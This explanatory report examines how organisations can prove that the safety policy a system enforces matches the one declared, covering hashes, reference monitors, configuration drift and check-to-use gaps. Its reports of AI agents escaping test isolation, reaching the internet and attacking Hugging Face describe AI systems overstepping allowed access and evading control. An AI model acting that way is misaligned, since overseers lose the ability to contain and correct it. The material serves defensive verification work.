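# Proving that the safety policy enforced was the one declared

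## What would it take to prove that the declared policy was the one enforced?

A safety policy is a set of rules about which actions or outputs a system must allow, block or record. Organisations that run AI models, cloud services and access-control systems write such policies, and many publish them. The published version is the declared policy. The enforced policy is the rule that the running system's behaviour follows, whatever its files contain. The two can differ unintentionally because several people and programs handle a policy between its publication and its enforcement. Engineers have worked on parts of this problem since the early 1970s, first for shared military computers and later for cloud services, and their methods are now relevant to AI systems that act on a user's behalf.

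Anyone can read a declared policy, but showing that a system followed it takes other evidence. In July 2026, a group of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents ran on experimental OpenAI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in August that models undergoing cybersecurity tests had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI had an isolation rule and controls to enforce it, but the agents still reached the internet.

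### From a sentence to an action

To illustrate the stages, suppose an AI agent works in an office and can send email. Its declared policy is that it may send email only to addresses at example.org, and that the system must deny everything else.

That sentence leaves some matters open. Does a blind-copy recipient count? Is an address at mail.example.org "at example.org"? Somebody has to settle such questions in order to write the rules in a form that a machine can read, which might come to two lines:

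```
default: deny
allow send_email if every recipient's domain == "example.org"
```

The organisation then computes a policy hash, a short fingerprint of the exact bytes of this file, and publishes it. When the system starts, a program called the policy engine loads a rule file from disk into memory and interprets it. Each time the agent tries to send a message, an enforcement point (here, a mail gateway) passes the recipients' addresses to the engine, gets back "allow" or "deny", and lets the message through or stops it. Finally, the system writes a record. A stronger form of record is a receipt, a signed entry that ties one decision to its input, its outcome and the version of the policy the engine used.

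Once the file is hashed, the two lines, rather than the sentence, are the declared policy for every technical purpose. If the programmer decided that subdomains do not count and a customer who read the sentence assumed that they do, no cryptography will reveal the disagreement, because it is about how the sentence was turned into code before the file was hashed.

### What a hash fixes

A hash function turns an input of any length into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, one of the most widely used, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two different inputs with the same hash. An organisation can therefore use a hash to commit to a policy file before revealing it. If it publishes the file's hash on 1 March and hands over the file in June, anyone can recompute the hash, and a match shows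 that the June file is, byte for byte, the one it committed to in March.

The file can stay secret in the meantime, which helps when the rules contain details an attacker could exploit, such as detection thresholds. Short policies need extra care because an outsider may be able to guess their contents. Someone who guessed the form of the email rule could hash it with each of ten thousand company domains and see which result matched. The usual remedy is to attach a long random value to the file before hashing, and to reveal that value along with the file.

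The commitment fixes only the bytes of the policy file. Adding one space at the end of the file changes the hash but none of the decisions. Identical bytes can also yield different decisions under two versions of the policy engine, or under a single version if the rules refer to a list of approved domains in a separate file that the hash does not cover. A published hash is not evidence that any machine loaded the file. An organisation could also commit to both a strict file and a lax one, and later reveal whichever suits the question. Preventing this requires a single public register that lists commitments in order, and the date of a commitment is only as trustworthy as that register.

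### The claim and its five conditions

The claim that needs proof can be put exactly. For every request *x* at every time *t* in a stated period, the action that the system took equals the action that the declared policy *P* prescribes for *x* in the state at *t*:

```
A(x, t) = P(x, s(t))
```

Here *A* is what the system did, and *s(t)* is the set of facts, besides the request, that the policy depends on. The email rule as written depends on no such facts. A stricter version allowing mail only to current staff at example.org would depend on the staff list, so a decision that was right on Monday could be wrong by Friday if the list changed.

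The claim is hard to prove because it is universal and because *x* must cover everything the agent does, including actions that never reached the enforcement point. A single noncompliant message refutes the claim, and no number of compliant messages proves it. If *x* covered only the requests that the gateway handled, a system could satisfy the claim by deciding correctly on one message in ten and letting the rest bypass the gateway.

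The claim breaks into parts once the intermediate steps have names. Let *B* be the file to which the organisation committed, *R(t)* the rules in the engine's memory at time *t*, and *I* the decision that the engine reaches when it applies given rules to a request in a given state. Then:

```
A(x, t) = I(R(t), x, s(t))    every request met the rules
        = I(B, x, s(t))       the right rules were loaded, and stayed loaded
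        = P(x, s(t))          the engine read them as meant
```

The claim is true if all three equalities hold throughout the period. An outsider can know that it is true only if the evidence for the equalities is also sound. That gives five conditions, and the email agent can fail each of them separately.

The engine can load the wrong policy file if, for example, a deployment script points to an old directory. It then runs with last year's file, which allowed mail to any address. The published hash is still correct, but it matches the new file, which the engine never loaded.

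Suppose instead that the right file was in place at the start. At noon on Tuesday, an administrator adds a second domain to the running engine for an urgent job, then removes it at three o'clock. Checks on Monday and Wednesday both show the committed rules in memory, even though the agent worked for three hours on Tuesday under a rule that nobody had published.

The agent may also have command-line access. If it uses this to connect directly to an outside mail server, the message bypasses the gateway. The engine's record will still contain no errors, because the engine correctly answered every request it received.

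A subtler failure occurs when the engine misreads the policy. For example, it might test whether the recipient's address ends in "example.org", which would also allow a message to somebody at notexample.org. The message would go to a stranger even though the policy file was correct, it stayed in memory, and the gateway consulted the engine.

Evidence can fail to prove compliance even when the agent behaved perfectly. For example, if an operator's log lists only compliant messages, but the operator's staff could have deleted lines without leaving a trace, a verifier (the party that checks such evidence against what it expects) learns almost nothing from it.

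The claim could still be true by luck despite some of these failures. For example, the agent might have sent nothing to the extra domain during those three hours on Tuesday. A proof has to rule out luck, so it needs all five conditions. They differ in kind, so a technique that establishes one often does little to establish the others. The policy is loaded at one moment but has to stay in force over an interval. Showing that every request was checked against the rules requires examining the layout of the whole system to establish that no other path exists. Showing that the rules were read correctly requires showing that a program handles all possible inputs correctly. Sound evidence depends largely on who holds the signing keys and who can alter the records.

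### The reference monitor and accountable algorithms

Much of this analysis has a precedent in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force that set out the idea of a reference monitor. This is a mechanism that authorises or refuses each attempt by a user, or a program running for a user, to reach something in a computer system, such as a file. The system must invoke the monitor on every attempt, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

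Later work kept the rules and their enforcement apart in the same way. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* distinguishes a protection system, which specifies who may do what, from the reference monitor that enforces the specification. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) generalized the requirement of constant invocation into a design principle called complete mediation, under which the system checks every access to every object for authority. Two more of their principles apply to the email agent. Fail-safe defaults means that a system grants access only where a rule permits it, as the line "default: deny" specifies. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as simple and small as possible, so that, as in Anderson's third requirement, the engine is small enough for somebody to check.

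The reference monitor meets much of what the five conditions require. It checks every access, so an agent with a command line cannot bypass it. Its resistance to tampering keeps the rules in place, and its small size gives reviewers a chance of finding the faulty comparison that lets notexample.org through. But a reference monitor is designed to protect a machine's owner against the people who use the machine. It offers little to an outsider who doubts the owner, because the owner chooses the rules, can replace the monitor and keeps the audit trail.

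A second line of work starts from the doubting outsider. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law review article by computer scientists and lawyers, considers decisions that public bodies and companies have handed to software, such as counting votes, approving loans, selecting taxpayers for audit and granting visas. A person who receives such a decision usually cannot see the rule, and the authority may have good reasons to keep both the rule and other people's data private. Publishing the rule would not be enough in any case. Ed Felten, who co-wrote the law review article, separated two demands in posts quoted in P2P Foundation's *Accountable Algorithms*: that the public know what the algorithm is, and that a sceptical member of the public be able to verify afterwards that a particular run of it gave the correct output. A system can meet the first demand and fail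 the second, leaving the public unable to check whether the declared policy was the one enforced.

Their proposal combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The authority commits to its rule before it makes any decisions. For each decision, it commits to the input, announces the outcome, and supplies a proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed input, gives that outcome. An authority that used a different rule could not produce a valid proof. The talk abstract *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes the result as an audit log of automated decisions that the public can verify. A later proposal, *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, extends the approach to government records governed by secret rules, and adds a guarantee that nobody can back-date an entry.

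For the decisions this protocol covers, it hardly matters whether the right rules were loaded and stayed in place, because the proof fails unless the outcome matches the committed rule. The protocol is weak at mediation. A decision that an official makes by telephone, or a message that an agent sends from a command line, generates no proof and leaves no gap in the log to show that one is missing. Anderson's monitor is strong at mediation. Neither design checks whether the rules correctly translate the written policy, so a proof can be valid even when the translation is bad.

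### Who needs the proof

Different parties need different kinds of proof. A user of an AI service mostly cares about one request, such as whether the published rule on stored conversations applied to hers. A company that buys the email agent needs proof covering every message over the length of a contract, because one leaked document may put it in breach of its own obligations. Auditors need records they can test without relying on the audited firm's goodwill, and the law has begun to give them a formal role. California's governor signed two AI auditing bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that they define a covered AI audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed for compliance with state law, and that they bar unregistered persons from conducting one from January 2029. WilmerHale's *California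 Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes California as the third state with such a scheme, after Connecticut and Virginia. Regulators have the hardest task, because they may have to persuade a court over the objections of the company that generated their evidence.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes a published safety policy legally binding on its publisher. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million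 per violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework, and only the Attorney General may sue. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, late amendments added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. A developer has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, so for up to a month the public may be reading a version that the developer no longer follows. A developer may also redact the published text, for instance to protect trade secrets. It must then keep the unredacted information for five years, but the section does not require a hash that would later show the retained text to be the original. Most of what a framework must describe, such as how the developer sets risk thresholds or uses outside assessors, is procedure for people, so a policy engine could decide only a small part of it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer,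 Bateman and colleagues, 2026) uses its title to describe the law's approach and concludes that California still has to strengthen its capacity to verify.

The first public dispute under SB 53 was about what a framework meant. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, and its framework called for special safeguards at that level against behaviour such as deception or the sabotage of safety research. According to Fortune (2026), the group alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards, and OpenAI based its reply on the framework's wording. Better logs would not have resolved the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what *P* required.

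State officials said that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. In November the Attorney General sued OpenAI anyway, for unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experimental tests ran under strict control and constant oversight while it failed to comply with its own internal policies. It also alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. No court has yet tested these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted by Barmann (2026) in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, replied that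 the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has engaged constructively with the state. The dispute also shows how much a regulator depends on the company it is investigating. The complaint says that OpenAI lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, and Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 of those incidents. Both figures come from OpenAI, and the California Attorney General accuses it of refusing to give detailed information about the full set of incidents.

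## How does a declared safeguard come to be switched off without anyone noticing?

A safeguard can stop working without any change to its published policy file, so the policy hash still matches. One cause is configuration drift, the gradual departure of a system's actual settings from the intended ones. It tends to build up through small changes, each made for a reason, such as raising a limit during an outage, adding an exception for a test, or setting up a new server from an old template. Another cause is a gap in coverage, where some traffic never reaches the safeguard.

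Suppose that the developers of the office email agent want to test the mail gateway without involving the policy engine. They add a flag, a yes-or-no label that a program attaches to each request:

```
if request.internal_test:  send the message
else:                      ask the policy engine, record its answer,
                           then send or refuse
```

At first only the developers' test script sets the flag. A year later another team copies that script, including the flag, to build a tool for contractors. The contractors' agents can now write to anyone. The policy engine still works, but the gateway no longer sends it their messages to check. The recording step is in the same branch of the program as the check, so the program doesn't record those messages either.

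A filter that has been switched off can go unnoticed for a long time because users get what they asked for and have no reason to complain, whereas they report a filter that wrongly refuses their requests.

### Eleven months without biological classifiers

In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed a very similar fault in its periodic Risk Report. The company uses classifiers, programs that examine a model's conversations and block any that might help somebody build a biological weapon. It first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025. From then until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access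 to the models this way, and the vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations. The platforms' users generated about 133 million exchanges in total.

The cause was a flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no flagged conversation reached any review process. The flag broke two of the five conditions, because requests bypassed the rules and left no evidence that would have revealed the bypass. A hash of the classifiers' rules would not have helped, since the fault lay outside the rules.

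The vetting of contractors did not make up for the missing filter either. Outside vendors did the vetting, and Anthropic concedes that many of them could not have screened out people seeking chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at a vendor and used the access that came with it.

The raw transcripts had survived, so Anthropic could review them afterwards. It had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every human turn from the affected period and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who worked on the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to draw harmful answers out of a model. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 random red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning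 misuse, though a handful of conversations could have both harmless and harmful uses.

Anthropic concludes that the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That is reasonable based on the 62 transcripts, but it also depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag, since those would not have been among them. The review could also establish only what these contractors did, and for eleven months the safeguard would not have stopped anyone who did worse.

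Anthropic's February 2026 report, written while the gap was open, rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as very low. The company now says it should have rated the risk as low, and that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

Anthropic's larger worry is that the discovery points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that this is the right worry, and notes how long such mistakes tend to last and how widely they apply. He adds that if somebody claimed to have got past the classifiers, he would think it quite likely that the person had bypassed them rather than written a prompt that defeated them. If he is right, tests of how well a classifier resists clever prompts, which take up much of the public discussion of such safeguards, miss a large part of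 the risk.

### Several routes to one model

Some exemptions are deliberate and hard to avoid, because testers cannot measure what a model can do if a filter blocks its dangerous answers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that external cybersecurity evaluators and some early-access partners work with reduced safeguards. Each such arrangement creates another route to the same model, with its own settings that somebody can get wrong.

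Safeguards also differ between ordinary products. In 2024, Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI* reported that AI companies' chatbots and their APIs (the interfaces through which outside developers' programs use a model) could give quite different answers even when both used the same model, because the companies had added safeguards to the chatbots. Through the API, Claude replied that it had no definitive view on whether climate change is a hoax. Testing the chatbot therefore reveals little about an application another firm has built on the same model.

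Election safeguards have the same limitation. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* reports that when the company asked its models about candidates in the 2026 US midterms, Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 95% of the time. But a model can search only if the software around it supplies a search tool. In an application without one, the same model can't look up current candidate lists. Usage data can be just as incomplete. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimates that 0.51% of US conversations are specifically about elections or voting, but this covers only Claude.ai, the company's consumer app.

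A route can also exist without anyone having approved it. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic found that a flaw had let a few people working for its data-labelling vendors obtain an API key, a credential that lets a program call a model. They had used it to reach models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that the access lasted several weeks and, for about two of those weeks, included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no classifiers blocking biological content. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

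A test environment can also differ from its declared configuration. In four cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's models gained access to the open internet although they had been told they were in a simulation with no connection. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes this to a misconfiguration. One of these cases dated from January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until August, after searching some 481 million transcripts. The company began looking in July only because OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. By its own account, Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment itself.

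### One server in eight

Financial firms had this problem before AI companies did. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because one of its servers was running old software. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers, describes the sequence of events. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

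Knight used an automated router to split each customer's order into smaller orders and send them to exchanges. The router contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. While Power Peg was in use, a counter stopped it from sending more orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If the function was switched on again, it could now keep sending orders indefinitely.

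In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. The firm installed the new code on its eight servers in stages, starting on 27 July, but a technician missed one. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

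When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag still had its old meaning, so it started Power Peg. While processing 212 customer orders over about 45 minutes, the router sent millions of smaller orders and traded more than 397 million shares.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed those emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. While trying to find and fix the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and Power Peg began to run on those as well.

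An inspector who examined one server at random before the market opened would have had a seven-in-eight chance of finding the right software. If one machine among *n* is faulty, checking *k* of them finds it with probability *k/n*, so the inspector must check them all to be certain of finding it. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have identified the missed server and averted the losses. The same arithmetic applies to an AI company that serves a model from thousands of machines, because a hash of the filter on one machine is evidence only about that machine.

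### What publishing Grok's prompts could reveal

Knight's software was private, so only its staff could have noticed the mismatch. An AI company could publish its settings and let the public look for errors. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tried this in 2025 by publishing the system prompt for Grok, its chatbot that answers users on the social network X. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a company gives a model before any conversation.

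In May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised prompt change that directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, the company said that the change violated its internal policies and that somebody had circumvented its review process for prompts. It promised to add checks on prompt changes, set up a round-the-clock monitoring team and publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that xAI did not explain how an unauthorised person had gained such access or why the change at first went unnoticed. Users spotted the fault, as they had in February, when, according to PolitiFact, they found that somebody had altered Grok's answers about people who spread misinformation so that it would not name Musk.

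Whether publication would have exposed the May change depends on how the published file is connected to the running one. If Grok loaded its prompt directly from the public file, readers could see any edit an employee made to the prompt. If the public file is a copy, an employee who evades the review can change the live prompt and leave the copy alone. Readers would then see a prompt that Grok no longer used. They could suspect a difference from Grok's behaviour, as users did in May without any published prompt, but they could not compare the two texts.

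Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's account of the July failure. Late on 7 July, according to xAI, an update to code upstream of the chatbot unexpectedly added deprecated instructions, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. Grok published antisemitic messages, and the update was live for 16 hours before the chatbot went offline. If the old instructions came in through other code, as xAI says, someone reading the published prompt file might not have seen them, because the complete prompt existed only once the software had assembled it.

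The public instructions did give attentive readers some warning. PolitiFact recounts that over the weekend before the failure, xAI updated them to tell Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. After the antisemitic posts, xAI removed this line from the prompt for Grok 3, the version then in use. The removal suggests that the company thought the line had contributed, which is slightly at odds with attributing the failure to deprecated code. Outsiders cannot determine how much each mattered.

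Old prompts can also help reconstruct past behaviour. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters at the New York Times applied xAI's prompts from different dates to Grok through its API and put 41 political questions to each version. They could then show how successive instructions had changed the answers. The method works only for instructions the company has disclosed, and it assumes that the model behind the API behaves like the one on X.

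Even a complete and accurate prompt leaves out whatever the model learned in training. Grok 4, released that same month, looked up Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions. Its system prompt didn't tell it to do this and instead told it to seek sources representing all parties, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. A developer cited in the article thinks the most likely explanation is that the model "knew" that xAI had built it and that Musk owns xAI.

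### Comparing actual settings with intended ones

Engineers usually guard against drift by storing a description of how every machine should be set up, called the desired state, and repeatedly comparing it with each machine's actual setup. For the email agent, the desired state might list three mail gateways and, for each, the hash of the policy file, the version of the policy engine and the value of every flag. Every few minutes, a program compares the values on each gateway with this list. If they differ, it alerts an engineer or restores the intended value.

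Frequent comparison limits how long a fault can last. If the program runs every ten minutes, it will catch a lasting change within ten minutes, and after five on average. It can miss a change that somebody makes and reverses between two runs.

Such a comparison would have caught Knight's missing update on the day of the installation, if the list included all eight servers. It could also have caught the unauthorised Grok prompt in May, if the person who evaded the review could not alter the stored copy.

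Automatic correction needs more care because it makes every machine match the stored description, so an error in the description spreads to all of them. Knight's staff spread an error by hand when they returned seven working servers to the earlier version. A program whose stored description specified that version would have done the same thing faster. Correction can also destroy evidence. If a program resets a flag without first recording its value, investigators can't tell how long the safeguard was off or which requests went through in the meantime.

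Anthropic now applies some of these methods to tests of its models. It asks organisations that run cybersecurity evaluations on models with reduced safeguards to verify before each one that the environment has no internet access. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than intended. Figures for how much a systematic inspection can find are rare, but Anthropic has given one. In April 2026 it froze changes to the environments in which it trains models by trial and error, reviewed them, and flagged more than 10% of those in use. The problems included tasks a model could cheat on, broken tasks and misconfiguration, so the share with wrong settings alone may be lower. The company also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct automated warnings as false alarms. This left faulty environments in training for longer, much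 as leaving 97 emails unread delayed the discovery of Knight's fault.

### Finding the routes that nobody listed

A comparison covers only what is on its list. Let *N* be the set of routes to a model that the organisation has listed, and *W* the set of all routes that exist. Let *d(r)* be the setting that the declared policy requires on route *r*, and *a(r, t)* the actual setting at time *t*. Then:

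```
for every r in N:   a(r, t) = d(r)     what the comparison checks
for every r in W:   a(r, t) = d(r)     what the declared policy requires
```

The two statements are equivalent only if *N* contains every route in *W*. Suppose a project team installs a fourth mail gateway and tells nobody. The comparison program inspects the three gateways on its list, finds them correct and reports full compliance. Running it every second instead of every ten minutes would not detect the fourth gateway.

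A comparison would probably have missed the absence of Anthropic's classifiers, because the company had left its human feedback platforms out of its risk assessment. It might have missed the problem even if the platforms had been listed. If the stored settings included the rule that traffic with the internal-use flag skips the classifiers, the software was following its settings, and the error was in which traffic carried the flag.

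Knight's compliance staff had the same problem with their own list of controls. The SEC said their first assessment consisted largely of listing existing controls and confirming that they worked. That assessment could not reveal that the router lacked a control it needed. Their written description of the firm's systems at first left out a whole trading group. It also left out another important trading desk until July 2012, although a mistake at that desk had cost the firm nearly $7.5 million in October 2011.

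A more reliable inventory starts with a count of requests at the machines that run the model. Every request has to reach one of these machines, so the organisation can compare that count with the number of requests the classifiers examined, without having to guess in advance which routes bypass them. Suppose that the machines answered 1,000,000 requests in a day, the classifiers examined 970,000, and approved exemptions account for 20,000. The remaining 10,000 came by a route that nobody has listed, or under a flag that somebody misused.

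The count has to come from a part of the system that the exemption cannot switch off, such as billing records or a separately run log. The exemptions also need limits, because an inventory entry for "internal use, any volume" would make the totals match no matter how many requests were exempted. If each exemption has a named owner, an expiry date and an expected number of requests, a flag meant for a company's own staff stands out once 50,000 contractors are using it.

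## What can change between the moment of checking and the moment of use?

A policy engine can check every request on every route and still let through an action that the policy forbids, because conditions can change between the engine's decision and the system's action. Security engineers call this interval the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap. If the mail gateway approves a message at 10:00 and sends it at 10:30, anything the approval depended on could change during that half hour.

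The classic example involves files on Unix systems, where some programs run with an administrator's privileges on behalf of an ordinary user. Before such a program writes to a file the user has named, it should check that the user has permission to write to it. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) describes the usual code. The program checks whether the user may write to the file with that name and, if so, opens the file with that name. But the name may refer to one file at the check and another at the opening, in which case the program writes, with an administrator's privileges, to a file whose permissions it never checked.

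The weakness comes from using the file's name twice, because the operating system looks up the name afresh each time by following the path through every directory in it. After opening a file, a program can instead use a file descriptor, a number that the operating system ties directly to the open file. No other program can make that number refer to a different file, so a program avoids this gap if it opens the file once and does all its checking and writing through the descriptor.

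According to Bishop and Dilger, an attacker can exploit the flaw only if the program has an interval between two steps that depend on each other, and somebody untrusted can change what the name refers to during that interval. The second condition depends on the machine, because one poorly protected directory in the name's path is enough to allow the change. The same program can therefore be safe on one computer and unsafe on another, which limits what one can learn from reading its source code. A prototype scanner flagged 24 suspicious pairs of steps in sendmail, a widely used mail program, and an analyst found that five were real flaws. One let users read other people's confidential files. Sendmail 8.7 fixed it with a call that acts on the open file instead of on a name.

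The request or the facts behind a decision can change after the policy engine has approved an action. The rules, or the program that applies them, can also change between two inspections that both find them correct.

### An approved message goes to a different address

Suppose the email agent asks to send a contract to "Priya Shah", a name in the office address book. At 10:00 the gateway looks up the name, finds priya@example.org, and gets "allow" from the policy engine. The company also requires a person to approve contracts, so the message waits. At 10:20 a colleague changes Priya Shah's entry in the address book to her address at an outside consultancy. At 10:30 the approver clicks "send", the mail program looks up the name again, and the contract leaves the company. The rules never changed, the engine applied them correctly, and the log accurately shows an approved message to Priya Shah.

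The gateway can prevent this as a careful Unix program does, by passing on the address it checked instead of the name. It can also compare what it checked with what is about to be used. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) proposes such a comparison for agents that work in a web browser. The system records the recipient and amount that a person approved, inspects the request as it leaves, and aborts if either differs.

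Other facts can change even if the address stays the same. Suppose the stricter rule allows mail only to current staff, and Priya leaves the company at 10:15. Her address is still the same at 10:30, so the comparison succeeds, but the message breaks the policy. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) handles such cases by making each approval valid for one use and tying it to the facts at the time. If a manager approves payment of an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval lapses. Designers still have to decide which facts count, and each fact they add creates another reason to go back to the approver.

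### AI agents act on what they saw earlier

AI agents make these gaps longer because a language model can spend seconds reasoning between checking something and acting on it. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) tried to measure and reduce the problem. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) calls their paper the first dedicated study of such gaps in agents and lists only one other paper on the subject.

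Lilienthal and Hong began with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test suite in which agents handle simulated bank accounts, workplace chats, travel bookings and office files. They kept 66 suitable tasks, each needing at least two tool calls. They reviewed these by hand and judged that 56 contained a possible gap, where an early call reads something such as a calendar and a later call assumes it has not changed.

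They then tried three defences. The first rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later, but this reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. The second was a monitor that used GPT-4o to label risky pairs of tools from their descriptions and then watched for those pairs. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the suite's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. The third combined a risky pair of tools into one, which removed the model's reasoning step between them. With all three in place, the share of runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the average gap fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08.

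In a set of 66 tasks, the fall from 12% to 8% is about three tasks, which is too few to conclude much from. The shorter gap is firmer evidence, since it comes from removing the model's thinking time and should carry over to newer models. However, the system fuses only the pairs that the monitor labels, and the monitor misses most pairs. Another program can also change a file in much less than 0.08 seconds.

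Web pages are harder to control than files because they change on their own. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents that operate a browser, and every one acted on an outdated page in at least one kind of test. In one test, the agent had to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was planning. Agents that identified a button through the page's code, rather than its screen position, often succeeded when the layout moved but failed when the button stayed in place and the price beside it changed. A stable reference, like a file descriptor, leads to the right object but doesn't guarantee that its contents are the same.

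Jiang and colleagues built a remedy that watches the page while the agent plans. It cancels the action if it has recorded a relevant change. This cuts the gap between checking and acting from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second, but cannot remove it, because browsers give outside programs no standard way to freeze a page.

### Deciding whether two actions are the same

Any comparison between an approved action and the one about to happen needs a definition of "the same action". Comparing the text is too strict, since priya@example.org and priya@EXAMPLE.ORG are one mailbox. Wang (2026), in *CAVA*, proposes translating every action into a canonical form, a standard description that should come out the same however the agent expressed the action. Its fields include the tool, the operation, the target, the systems affected and whether anyone can reverse the result. The system then hashes that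 description:

```
C(a) = canonical form of action a
F(a) = H(canon(C(a)))
```

Here *canon* writes selected fields of the description in a fixed order, and *H* is a hash function. The approval applies to the fingerprint *F(a)*. Just before the action runs, the system recomputes the fingerprint and checks that it matches the approved one.

If two forms of one action get different fingerprints, an approval for one does not cover the other, and the approver has to review the same action twice. The consequences are worse for a prohibition. If the translation treats a dangerous command as new when the agent adds a harmless option or runs it from inside another command, a rule that blocks the original fingerprint will let the command through.

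The opposite error occurs when two different actions share a fingerprint, so that approving one authorises the other. If the canonical form of an email left out the attachment, approval to send Priya the lunch menu would also allow sending her the contract. Whoever defines the canonical form must therefore choose its fields carefully. If it included the type of software that carried out the action, the same email would have different fingerprints when sent from a command line and through a browser.

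Wang tested CAVA on 96 scenarios in 384 variants. It scored perfectly on all nine measures, while a policy that matched literal text scored zero on seven of them. Wang designed the tests, chose simple methods for comparison, and describes the scores as evidence about this sample only. CAVA is the open part of a commercial product, and Wang withholds the product's full set of translators. The result shows that the scheme works where the translator can interpret the tool, but gives little evidence of how often a company's private tools would make it fail.

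An approval can also cover too little when the approved object depends on others. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, studied files that organisations approve before they deploy software or apply a policy. Such a file often tells a program to read other files, which determine much of what happens. In the histories of 20 public repositories (shared stores of a project's files), Hossen found 542 recorded changes to something that the approved run would read. In 296 of these (55%), the approved file stayed the same, so its hash would still have matched. Hossen selected projects whose approved files refer to others, so the percentage doesn't describe software in general.

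In one of Hossen's demonstrations, a policy file takes its thresholds from a separate configuration file. A one-line edit to the configuration reduced the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero, but the hash of the policy file still matched. The email rule's hash would also still match if somebody edited a separate list of approved domains.

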